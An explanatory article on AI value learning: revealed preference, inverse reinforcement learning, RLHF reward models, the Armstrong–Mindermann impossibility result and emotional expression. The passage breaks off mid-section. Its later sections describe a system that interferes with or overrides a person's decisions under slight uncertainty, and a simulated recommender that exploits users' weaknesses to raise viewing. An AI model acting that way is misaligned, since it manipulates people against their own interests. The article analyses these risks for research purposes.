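# Why human behaviour is an imperfect guide to human values: hidden emotion, inconsistency and conflict between people

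## What it means to learn what people want from what they do

In value learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system infers what people want from evidence about them, instead of being given a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. The evidence can be anything a person does that a machine can record, such as the route a driver takes, the film a viewer stops watching after ten minutes, or the answer a user marks as the better of two. Developers already train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude partly this way.

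Researchers took up the idea because people are bad at stating their goals in full. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human–robot interaction at Stanford University, told Quanta Magazine that people on the street would want a self-driving car to avoid collisions. A car with only that goal would drive too slowly and brake so often that its passengers would feel sick. Sadigh has been stuck in San Francisco behind a driverless car that had stopped for something like a windblown plastic bag.

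Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made the most influential case for having machines learn what people want from their behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes a "standard model" in which humans supply the objective and the machine pursues it. This works in chess, but he argues that in the wider world designers have very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly, and that a more capable machine will do more damage with a wrong one. He proposes three principles instead: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as far as possible, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

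Russell and his collaborators use a small game to illustrate why the uncertainty matters for safety. A robot must either book an expensive hotel room for Harriet or do nothing, which is worth 0 to her. The robot estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, so she can expect +10 if it books without asking. If it asks first, she will refuse whenever the room is worth less than 0 to her, which raises the average (to +18, if every value in the range is equally likely). A robot that is unsure therefore has a reason to ask, and to let Harriet switch it off. But the gain depends on Harriet answering correctly. If she gives the wrong answer with probability p, the +18 becomes 18 − 26p, and asking is worse than booking without asking once she errs more than about 31% of the time.

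In 2020 Russell told Quanta Magazine that there were two major difficulties in learning people's preferences from their behaviour. First, people's behaviour is so far from rational that it could be very hard to work out their true preferences from it. Second, preferences change, both over a lifetime and from moment to moment, with moods or circumstances that a machine might not notice. He had illustrated the first difficulty on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) with the example of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo. Because Lee played losing moves, a machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose.

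### Behaviour, preference, desire and value

Lee Sedol is an easy case, because everyone knows that Go players want to win. Most wants are less obvious, and it helps to separate four things that people usually treat as one in everyday speech. For example, a woman says she wants to eat well, but most evenings she buys a slice of cake on her way home, although the same shop sells fruit at the same price.

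Her **behaviour** is whatever a learner could observe, including her purchases and her remark about eating well. Russell uses the term just as broadly, to cover everything people have ever written or filmed, and even a failure to reply to a question. So the learner has evidence pointing in both directions before it applies any theory.

A **preference** is the woman's ranking of one option above another, whether or not it shows in what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are comparative, unlike notions such as being desired, which concern one thing at a time. She may prefer cake to fruit at six in the evening and also prefer a year of mostly fruit to a year of mostly cake. These preferences don't contradict each other as stated, but she will have trouble acting on both.

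A **desire** is a state that moves her towards something. The smell from the counter may set one off, and she may wish it didn't. A **value** is something she thinks is worth wanting or protecting after she has thought about it, perhaps her health. Philosophers have a similar idea, "ideally considered" preferences, which are those a person would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out what those would be for an actual person.

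The woman's purchases and her remark do not establish that she really wants to be healthy and that the cake is a lapse. She might talk about eating well because her friends do, and enjoy the cake without regret.

### Preferences that show in choices

Economists ran into this problem long before computer scientists did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed an influential response, which was to define preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. The theory that grew from this is called revealed preference. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, give the basic principle that a shopper who picks one bundle of goods when another was also available to her reveals a preference for the first over the second. Samuelson's "weak axiom" requires consistency, so if she has revealed a preference for x over y, she must not reveal a preference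 for y over x on another occasion.

In 1967 Afriat showed that if a finite record of prices and purchases satisfies a version of this consistency condition that also rules out longer cycles, then the shopper's choices maximise some utility function (a rule that gives each bundle a number). An observer can then treat her as if she were pursuing a single, coherent goal.

The cake buyer fails Samuelson's test within a week. She chooses the cake over the fruit on Monday and the fruit over the cake on Thursday, though both are available each day. An economist could make her choices fit the axiom by counting Monday's cake and Thursday's cake as different goods, but then almost any behaviour would pass. Calling her indifferent between cake and fruit would also account for the switch, but it wouldn't explain why she chooses the cake so often.

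A more basic objection is that choices are not preferences. Hausman (2012), a philosopher of economics, rejects the view that a person's preference ranking is just whatever their choices imply. He defends an account in which preferences are states of mind that lead to action only in combination with beliefs. If the woman buys carrot cake because she thinks it is good for her, her purchase is evidence that she cares about her health and is mistaken about the cake. The available options can also change beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor who would rather stay for tea than go home leaves in a hurry when his friend offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. He likes tea as much as before, but the offer has changed what he believes about his friend.

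AI researchers who infer preferences from behaviour draw on this economic tradition, and according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) they often take its picture of rational choice for granted. Revealed preferences are attractive because, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes, they rest on data that a machine can get, and welfare economists have studied the approach in depth. The paper adds that they give information only about choices people face in real life, and doubts that they should have much authority over what a machine does. On this view, the cake buyer's habits are at best a weak proxy for her happiness or autonomy.

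### Working backwards from acts to rewards

Computer scientists describe the same project in different terms. A reward function assigns each outcome or act a number for how much the person wants it. A policy describes what the person does in every situation, for instance "in the shop after work, cake with probability 0.7 and fruit with probability 0.3; at home on Sundays, cook". Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that yields as much reward as possible.

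Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. Russell proposed the idea in 1998 and developed it with Andrew Ng in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defines the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The reward function is useful because it carries over to new situations. A robot that had learned how much the cake buyer cared about taste, health and cost could help her choose from a menu in a foreign city, while one that merely copied her would know what to do only at her usual shop.

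If a learner assumes that a person's choices are always optimal, meaning the best available by that person's own standards, it can only conclude that someone who chose cake on seven evenings and fruit on one is indifferent between the two. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore needs to allow for some error.

### The Boltzmann model

The usual allowance is the Boltzmann choice model, which assumes that people choose better options more often but make random errors. It says that the probability of choosing an option a is

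P(a) ∝ exp(βu(a)),

where u(a) is the option's utility to the person (its value under her reward function) and β is a number, zero or greater, that represents how rational she is. To turn the right-hand side into a probability, one divides it by the sum of the same expression over all the options. When β is zero she picks at random. As β grows, she picks the best option more and more reliably, and in the limit she never misses.

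Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one justification for this curve. If an observer knows only that a person's choices come within some margin of the best reward on average, the Boltzmann model is the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. A wider margin gives a lower β.

Now suppose that the woman buys cake on 70% of evenings and fruit on the other 30%. Dividing one probability by the other makes the sum cancel:

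0.7 / 0.3 = exp(β × [u(cake) − u(fruit)]).

Taking logarithms gives β × [u(cake) − u(fruit)] = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. From the purchases alone, a learner can infer only this product, not β or the utility gap separately. If β is 0.1, the gap is 8.5, meaning she badly wants cake but is very erratic about getting it. If β is 5, the gap is 0.17, meaning she is a careful shopper with hardly any preference. Both descriptions predict that she buys cake on 70% of evenings.

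More data would give the learner a more precise estimate of the product, but would not help it tell a strong want with a lot of noise from a weak want with little. After 100 evenings a statistician could place the product at 0.85, give or take about 0.43, and after 10,000 evenings the margin would shrink to about 0.04. The ambiguity matters when anyone compares her with someone else, who may buy cake more often but want it less. Suppose her flatmate buys cake 90% of the time, for a product of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. If his β is 5 and hers is 0.5, the gaps are about 0.44 for him and 1.7 for her.

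A second problem is that the model always treats the more frequent choice as the preferred one, because β cannot be negative. Consider a learner that sets β at 1 and is weighing two hypotheses: she prefers cake by 0.85, or she prefers fruit by 0.85. Each evening of cake multiplies the odds in favour of cake by 7/3, and each evening of fruit divides them by the same amount. After ten typical evenings, seven of cake and three of fruit, the odds are about 30 to 1 for cake. If she actually prefers fruit but gives in to temptation seven times out of ten, the learner will become steadily more certain of the wrong answer, because the model does not allow for errors that mostly go one way. A formal proof shows more generally that a learner cannot determine what people want from their behaviour without some assumption about how they err.

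Researchers have adapted the model to some kinds of systematic error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for example, models people who are still learning what they like. It replaces the true utility in the formula with the person's current estimate of it, and assumes that the estimate approaches the truth over time. This would suit a woman who has never tasted the fruit, but it would not help with one who chooses the cake knowing that she will regret it.

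### The same assumption in ratings

This matters for today's chatbots because their training relies on the same assumption. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs, and the standard way of learning that reward is the Boltzmann model under another name.

The basic method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who wanted to train systems on tasks that people can recognise when done but cannot easily demonstrate or specify. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict these judgements by assigning each clip a reward, and a second network learned to act to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach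 a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which nobody had an obvious reward function.

OpenAI later applied the recipe to text in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the pipeline that has since become standard. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. They then train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

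To get from choices to rewards, the second stage relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))],

where r is the reward. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1. Jeon and colleagues make the connection explicit: they treat a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done, and a comparison as a choice from two, and the same equation covers both. If raters prefer answer A 70% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of 0.85, just as it would for cake. It has no way to know whether A is much better and the raters were careless, or A is slightly better and they were paying close attention.

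Christiano and colleagues reasoned that raters make some mistakes however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random. With this assumption, a 70% preference implies a gap of about 0.96 instead of 0.85. The same ratings therefore produce a different estimate of what people want when the assumption about their errors changes.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, calls this model a useful approximation that often works well. Critics object mainly to treating preferences as values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that developers have done this, and that it will align AI with human values only if the underlying economic theory is right. Like the woman at the cake counter, a rater who clicks on the more flattering of two answers may be showing a preference rather than a value.

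### Where the evidence goes wrong

Three obstacles make it hard to learn what people want from what they do, and each violates an assumption in the formulas above.

The Boltzmann model treats people's errors in acting on their desires as random, but emotions push behaviour in particular directions. The woman may buy cake because she is lonely, and chat cheerfully at the till to hide it. A learner watching her would conclude that she is happy and loves cake.

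The model assumes that one utility function explains all of a person's choices, but those choices can be inconsistent. A woman who buys cake on Monday may throw half of it away on Tuesday and sign up for a diet on Wednesday. Ratings can be inconsistent too, since a rater may judge the same pair of answers differently the second time.

Different people's values can conflict. A standard reward model fits a single reward to the comparisons of many raters, as though they all came from one person with slightly unreliable judgement. If the woman's flatmate wants cake in the house every evening and she has asked him to stop bringing it home, no single reward for cake will describe what both of them want.

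## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

Hidden emotions, inconsistent choices and conflicting values would all be easier to handle if a learner could tell which of a person's acts were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour is enough on its own to identify them. The basic proof takes two lines, and most of the paper examines whether a modest extra principle, such as preferring simple explanations, would make this possible.

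### Splitting behaviour into wants and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three objects: her reward function R, here with values between −1 and 1, her policy π, and a planner p that turns R into π, so that

p(R) = π.

The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including sound reasoning, habit, haste and bias. A perfectly rational planner always finds the action that brings the most reward, while a Boltzmann planner usually does. A planner and a reward function are "compatible" with a person's behaviour if together they correctly predict everything she does.

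To make the learner's job as easy as possible, the paper then assumes that the learner already has the whole policy, π. For the cake buyer, this includes what she would buy on holiday, after a pay rise or during a fruit shortage, even if none of these ever happens. Watching her for longer would therefore add nothing. The learner only has to work out how much of π comes from her wants and how much from her planning.

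Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged, but this is harmless because the ranking of the options stays the same. Several reward functions may also fit what someone does in one environment. If she always acts optimally, a learner can narrow them down by watching her in enough different environments, but this does not work if her planning may be faulty in unknown ways.

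### Any want fits any behaviour

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always produces π, so the person's actual behaviour comes out whatever reward function goes in. Conversely, for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. Lee Sedol's supposed wish to lose is an example of such a reward function.

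Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They also put it in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, a learner has to add up over all the planners the person might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

The last term is the probability, before any observation, that she plans in a particular way. Without it, the sum is undefined.

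Suppose the cake buyer chooses fruit on Thursday and Saturday and cake on the other five evenings of the week, or about 70% of the time. The table gives four explanations for this pattern, each with made-up rewards.

| Explanation | Her reward on a Monday | Her reward on a Thursday | Her planner | What a helpful robot would buy on Monday and Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves cake, likes an occasional change, plans well | cake 1, fruit 0 | cake 0, fruit 1 | picks the best option | cake, then fruit |
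| Wants to be healthy, is weak-willed | cake 0, fruit 1 | cake 0, fruit 1 | gives in to cake except on Thursdays and Saturdays | fruit both days |
| Hates cake, always picks the worst | cake −1, fruit 0 | cake 0, fruit −1 | picks the worst option | fruit, then cake |
| Wants nothing | all 0 | all 0 | follows a fixed routine | it makes no difference |

All four predict cake on Monday and fruit on Thursday, every week. A learner that starts by giving them probabilities of 60%, 30%, 1% and 9% will still give them the same probabilities after 10,000 evenings, because no purchase is more likely under one than under another. The Boltzmann learner in the previous section became steadily more confident that she preferred cake only because it had ruled out weakness of will from the start.

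### How badly a robot could do

A robot acting on the wrong explanation would let her down, and the size of the loss is what Armstrong and Mindermann call regret. It is the difference between the reward that the best possible policy would have earned her and the reward that the robot's policy actually earns. They borrow a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a robot whose reward signal may be corrupted in any way at all. Whatever policy π the robot follows,

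max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

There is always some reward function she might have under which the robot's regret is at least half the largest regret possible across all policies and reward functions.

Suppose the robot has to buy either cake or fruit. Its largest possible regret is 2, when it buys an item worth −1 to her and leaves behind one worth +1. If it buys cake with probability q, its expected regret is 2q if she hates cake and loves fruit, and 2(1 − q) if she loves cake and hates fruit. One of these is always at least 1, so the robot can do no better in the worst case than an expected regret of 1, which it achieves by tossing a coin. If it assumes nothing about how she errs, it can't improve on that guarantee however long it watches her.

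### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The explanation that the woman hates cake and always picks the worst option seems needlessly complicated. When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Computer scientists measure simplicity precisely with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Learners can avoid many impossibility results of this kind by giving shorter programs a higher starting probability.

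Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here, because some absurd explanations are extremely short. They construct three, which they call degenerate:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** She wants nothing, and her planner produces π whatever she wants.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for whatever she does.** Each action earns 1 if it is the one she actually takes and 0 otherwise, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
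- **The greedy pair with both signs reversed.** Each action she takes earns −1, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These correspond to "wants nothing", "loves cake" and "hates cake" in the table. The greedy pair looks sensible only because the table covers one small choice. Applied to her whole life, it would imply that she wanted to miss every train she missed and to burn her hand whenever she touched a hot pan.

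A programmer can turn any compatible pair (p, R) into the policy by adding an instruction to apply p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A programmer can also build any of the degenerate pairs by adding a few lines to a program for the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore always close to the shortest explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that a sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which of her acts are mistakes and how bad they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shortest program for her policy takes a million bits, a degenerate pair adds 50 and the sensible pair adds 1,000. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit halves the starting probability, so the learner would favour the degenerate pair by 2^950 to 1. Since both pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, no observation of it would change those odds.

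The sign reversal is a problem even if the sensible pair of planner and reward function has the shortest possible description. Putting a minus sign in front of both makes the description only slightly longer and leaves her behaviour the same. A learner could therefore choose a pair that is almost as simple but has her wanting the exact opposite of what she wants.

### What counts as a reasonable language

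A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the woman's true planner and reward function, which would make the right answer the shortest. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages. They list six basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating both, and call a language c-reasonable if converting any planner-reward pair into a degenerate or sign-reversed one adds at most c bits. The value of c is a matter of judgement, and they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

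The condition is mild, since ordinary programming languages can search for the best action with a short loop. A language that made the sensible explanation shortest by a wide margin would need a built-in theory of human error, which its designer would have had to get from somewhere. The case for calling a language reasonable is weaker when only a few bits separate a pair from its opposite. For example, many optimisation programs minimise a cost function instead of maximising a reward, and a language built around that convention might make the reversed pair slightly shorter.

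Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. Counting running time as well as length would penalise the greedy pair, which recomputes the policy for every possible action. But the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself, and the paper sketches how to speed up the other two by letting the planner read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one part that is trivially simple. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a programmer could get around this by using the indifferent pair for some situations and the greedy pair for the rest.

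### How strong the simplicity argument is

There is a proof that degenerate explanations are short, given a reasonable language. The paper only conjectures that sensible explanations are longer, and it offers three kinds of support for this.

Describing human error takes a lot of detail. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner has to include such facts for every situation she might face. The degenerate pairs include none of them, because under those pairs she either never errs or errs by the same amount at every step.

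People disagree about what counts as an error. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which many people's choices violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If what counts as an error depends on who is judging, a person's behaviour alone cannot show whether they made one. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, without finding one.

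The sensible pair may still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. If she acts by consulting something like a list of wants and then planning badly, the shortest program for her policy might contain that list and that faulty planner. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since the programmer would have to build the sensible pair first. The complexity of the sensible explanation doesn't rule this out, because her behaviour is complicated too. Philosophers' failure to find a simple rule is only weak evidence that none exists, since a rule can exist without anyone having found it.

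A related objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. A physicist could explain the history of the universe by supposing that it began empty, under a law that lists everything that happens next. This explanation looks just as degenerate as a planner that lists everything the woman does.

The difference is what the explanation is for. Physicists mainly want to predict what happens, including what would happen if circumstances changed, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner has all such predictions about the woman from the start. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this setup with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer treats something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. A robot attributes preferences to the woman in order to satisfy them, and two explanations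 that predict equally well can require it to make opposite purchases. The objection weakens the claim that a simplicity rule would pick a degenerate explanation, but it gives no reason to trust the rule to find the right one, and it does not affect Theorem 1.

### How people manage it

Although behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants, people seem to infer each other's wants from it every day. The woman's flatmate may see her hesitate at the counter and correctly guess that she is trying to give up cake. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* reports experiments in which participants watched others make choices and judged what they liked. A model that works backwards from choices to preferences predicted the participants' judgements, and in one experiment participants did not expect the people they watched to choose perfectly. So people can apparently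 infer preferences while allowing for error.

Armstrong takes up this objection in *Is my result wrong* and admits that he found his own result counter-intuitive at first. He answers that people share an "empathy module", a mental system that turns someone's behaviour into an estimate of what they want. Because humans are so alike, the flatmate's estimate will resemble a neighbour's, and both will resemble the woman's estimate of herself. The flatmate is right by the woman's standards because the two use nearly the same system.

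On this account, people start with assumptions about what others are likely to want and what a mistake looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because observation can't supply them. One example from later work is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry and not enjoying it. This seems obvious, but a machine without the assumption could just as well conclude that the person was enjoying it.

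Armstrong concludes that both sides are right, because one can infer preferences from behaviour with the shared assumptions but not without them. The woman's agreement with her flatmate is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since she will confirm his mistake if they share the blind spot behind it.

The shared assumptions work in typical situations but might fail for people who had radically altered their own minds. They also vary between cultures. Armstrong cites a 1984 study by Joan Miller, which found that Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character and Indians by the circumstances. An American might attribute the woman's cake to greed, while an Indian might attribute it to the shop being on her way home.

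Programmers often add such assumptions without noticing. Armstrong describes a team that builds a clickbait detector by collecting examples, training a neural network on them and adjusting it until the results look right. At each step they rely on their own sense of which headlines people click on but don't really want to read. They are putting their own judgements into the system, though they may think of it as debugging. Armstrong does not object, so long as they realise that others may judge differently and that the detector may fail on unfamiliar material.

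### Asking her, scanning her or consulting a language model

The woman has said that she wants to eat well. Her policy includes everything she would say in every situation, so Theorem 1 applies to this remark as it does to any other act. The remark is consistent with the explanation that she loves cake if she also likes to sound sensible. To count it as evidence against that explanation, a learner must assume that people's statements about what they want are usually sincere and accurate. This is often a good assumption, though Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, point out that people often don't say what they really want.

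The theorem covers only what a person does, so data about her brain would go beyond it. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate how the same behaviour can fit different desires. Alice has a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls, matching his bet and ending the hand. She may want Bob's money and be going by the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his manner that he has the winning cards, and hope to flatter him by losing. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this hand.

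If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show what she wants. In one version, the program estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. In the other, it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. This works only because the programmer gave the variables accurate names, such as "card estimate". Neurons have no such labels, so a scientist who found two circuits competing in the woman's brain at the cake counter would still have to decide which was the want and which was the weakness. Brain data can rule out explanations that behaviour leaves open, but we need a normative assumption to say what the remaining parts mean.

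A language model trained on human writing looks more promising. Its training text is full of explanations of why people act as they do, in diaries about broken diets, novels about temptation and letters to advice columns. Such a model could plausibly predict that most readers would think the woman is struggling with temptation, and that hardly any would say she hates cake and always picks the worst option. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because what people say about her is itself behaviour, which a system can learn to predict.

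To get from there to what she wants, however, someone has to assume that people's verdicts are largely right. That assumption is normative, so the theorem still applies when a language model is used. The language model would still be a large practical gain. Gorman and Armstrong think that writing out all the necessary assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex, and the language model would replace most of them with one instruction to trust certain judgements.

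The designer would still have to choose whose judgements to trust. People from different cultures may explain the same purchase differently, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. Written judgements are also likely to be least reliable in situations that nobody has written about.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also depends on an assumed model of how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied whether designers could influence people to express preferences that fit the assumed model more closely.

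### Learning people's errors from data

Another approach is to let a system learn how people err instead of specifying this in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this in simulation. It gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A system that allowed only for random errors could not distinguish underestimating the work from wanting to finish even later.

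The researchers simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned perfectly, and five had systematic biases, such as seeing only nearby rewards, being overconfident about where a move would lead, or giving in to a small reward on the way to a larger one. The researchers also made a second version of each agent that made random errors as well. A neural network had to learn both how the agent planned and what the rewards were from 8,000 examples of behaviour. Its score was the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would earn by acting on the rewards the network had inferred.

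Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues had to make assumptions to infer rewards from behaviour. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption, since real people probably have different biases in different areas of life. The network could still mistake an agent that maximised its reward for one that minimised the opposite reward, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one method, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the examples and had it infer the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other, they gave it no rewards but first trained its planner to imitate a perfectly rational agent, assuming that the real agent was close to rational.

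Averaged over the twelve agents, the method with known rewards scored 89.5% and the method that started near rationality scored about 86%. Assuming random errors scored 79.7%, and assuming perfect rationality scored 67%. Learning the biases therefore worked better than assuming the wrong ones. When the researchers removed the near-rational starting point from the second method, its score fell to 2.6%.

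That collapse is close to an experimental demonstration of the theorem. The network without the rational starting point was the best of all at predicting behaviour, yet it learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. For the perfectly rational agent, it predicted about 72% of moves in new grids, compared with about 64% for the same network with the starting point.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about their positive results. When they replaced the neural network with an exact planner that correctly assumed the agent was rational, the score for that agent rose to 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning biases. This holds only where the exact planner's assumption is roughly right. On an agent that was otherwise rational but made random errors, the exact planner scored 8.7%, while the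 learned planners scored around 90%. These agents were simulated and had well-defined biases, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on people.

A person's errors can even help a learner that knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which going for either of two rewards means risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward she prefers, so watching her doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist heads for the reward she values more, so her direction reveals it. This works only if the learner already knows that she is an optimist. Other researchers' models of particular errors, such as impatience, also assume the form of the error in advance.

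### When the learner can change what people do

Whether a system has helped someone or manipulated her also depends on which of her actions reflect her wants and which are errors. Suppose an advertising system finds a message that makes the woman buy cake seven evenings a week. One explanation is that the message revealed or created a real want, which she is now satisfying rationally. Another is that her wants have not changed and the message has overridden her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations can fit everything she does before and after the message.

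A system that is only slightly unsure which explanation is right may have a reason to interfere. Suppose leaving her alone scores 10 by her present wants. Overriding her with a message would score 9.9 by those wants, but it would also give her a new want that is very easy to satisfy, by which the outcome scores 20. If the system gives a 1% probability to the new want being her real one, the expected score from interfering is 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 9.9 = 10.001. This is just above 10, so the system interferes, although it is 99% sure that it is making her worse off. If she is not fully rational, the system may gain by taking over her decisions even when it knows exactly what she wants, because it could carry them out better than she does.

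Gorman and Armstrong argue that it matters whether an AI system learns people's values or their biases first. A system that has learned only what people want must offer them something they value to get its way, whereas one that has learned only how they err can exploit them without giving anything in return. They conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that it should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour.

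They illustrate the point with a simulated video recommender, which picks one of 1,000 videos each day and earns a point if the user watches it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user finishes it is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The benefit to the user depends only on preferences and equals 10 − 100Δ_R², where zero means that the video was no better than whatever else they would have done with the time.

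A recommender that had complete information about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off by about 2.4 points a day. Another, which always chose the video closest to users' preferences, got them to finish only about 46%, but left them better off by about 3 points a day. Among the systems designed to maximise viewing, one that started with information only about preferences did the least harm at first, and one that started with information only about irrationalities did the most. As both learned the rest from what users watched, their effects moved towards the same loss of 2.4 points a day.

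The simulation gives only limited support to the conclusion. Preferences and weaknesses have exactly the same effect on viewing, and the formula for the user's benefit leaves weaknesses out, so information about weaknesses alone almost automatically leads to worse results for users at the start. The recommender that left users better off also had full information, but it had a different goal. Learning preferences first only delayed the harm, because the recommenders that maximised viewing all reached the same outcome.

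The advice is also hard to follow. Gorman and Armstrong themselves accept that a system that learns what people want will inevitably learn something about how they err. A robot that has learned that the cake buyer wants fruit, and observes her buying cake five evenings a week, has already identified her weakness for cake.

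## Emotions that people hide or that cover other emotions

A learner that cannot tell from the lonely woman's purchases why she buys cake might look at her face as well. Faces, sighs and tones of voice are often the quickest clues to what someone wants. But people control what they show, as she does when she chats cheerfully at the till. (Loneliness may also change what she buys, which is a separate problem.)

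### Why an emotion is evidence of a desire

Appraisal theories in psychology hold that an emotion reflects how a person judges an event in relation to what she cares about. If a woman's face falls when she finds that a shop has sold out of cake, she presumably wanted some. If she looks relieved, she may have been hoping that something would stop her from buying it. She buys fruit instead in both cases, but her expression suggests opposite desires.

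An observer can use this link in reverse to infer a person's desires from her expression, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from actions. He considers what she might want, estimates how likely each desire would be to produce that expression, and favours the desires that predict it best. He also has to consider what she expected, since people aren't disappointed by outcomes they saw coming. In *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions* (2018), Yang Wu and colleagues found that people could tell from someone's reaction to an outcome whether she had wanted it, and that a Bayesian model closely matched their judgements. Houlihan and colleagues (2023) modelled the forward step, with a model that inferred the preferences and expectations of players in a high-stakes game and used these to predict which emotions observers would expect the players to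 feel.

Expressions are behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. To infer from the woman's face what she wants, a machine needs the normative assumption that people tend to look pleased when they get what they want. This assumption is sensible for people who let their feelings show.

### How feelings and expressions come apart

**Suppression** means hiding a felt emotion. Eldesouky, Gross and English (2025), in *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, give the examples of someone who says nothing when insulted and a card player who keeps a straight face with an unbeatable hand. The insulted person wants an apology, or at least for the insults to stop. A learner that sees no reaction has no reason to think the insult bothered them.

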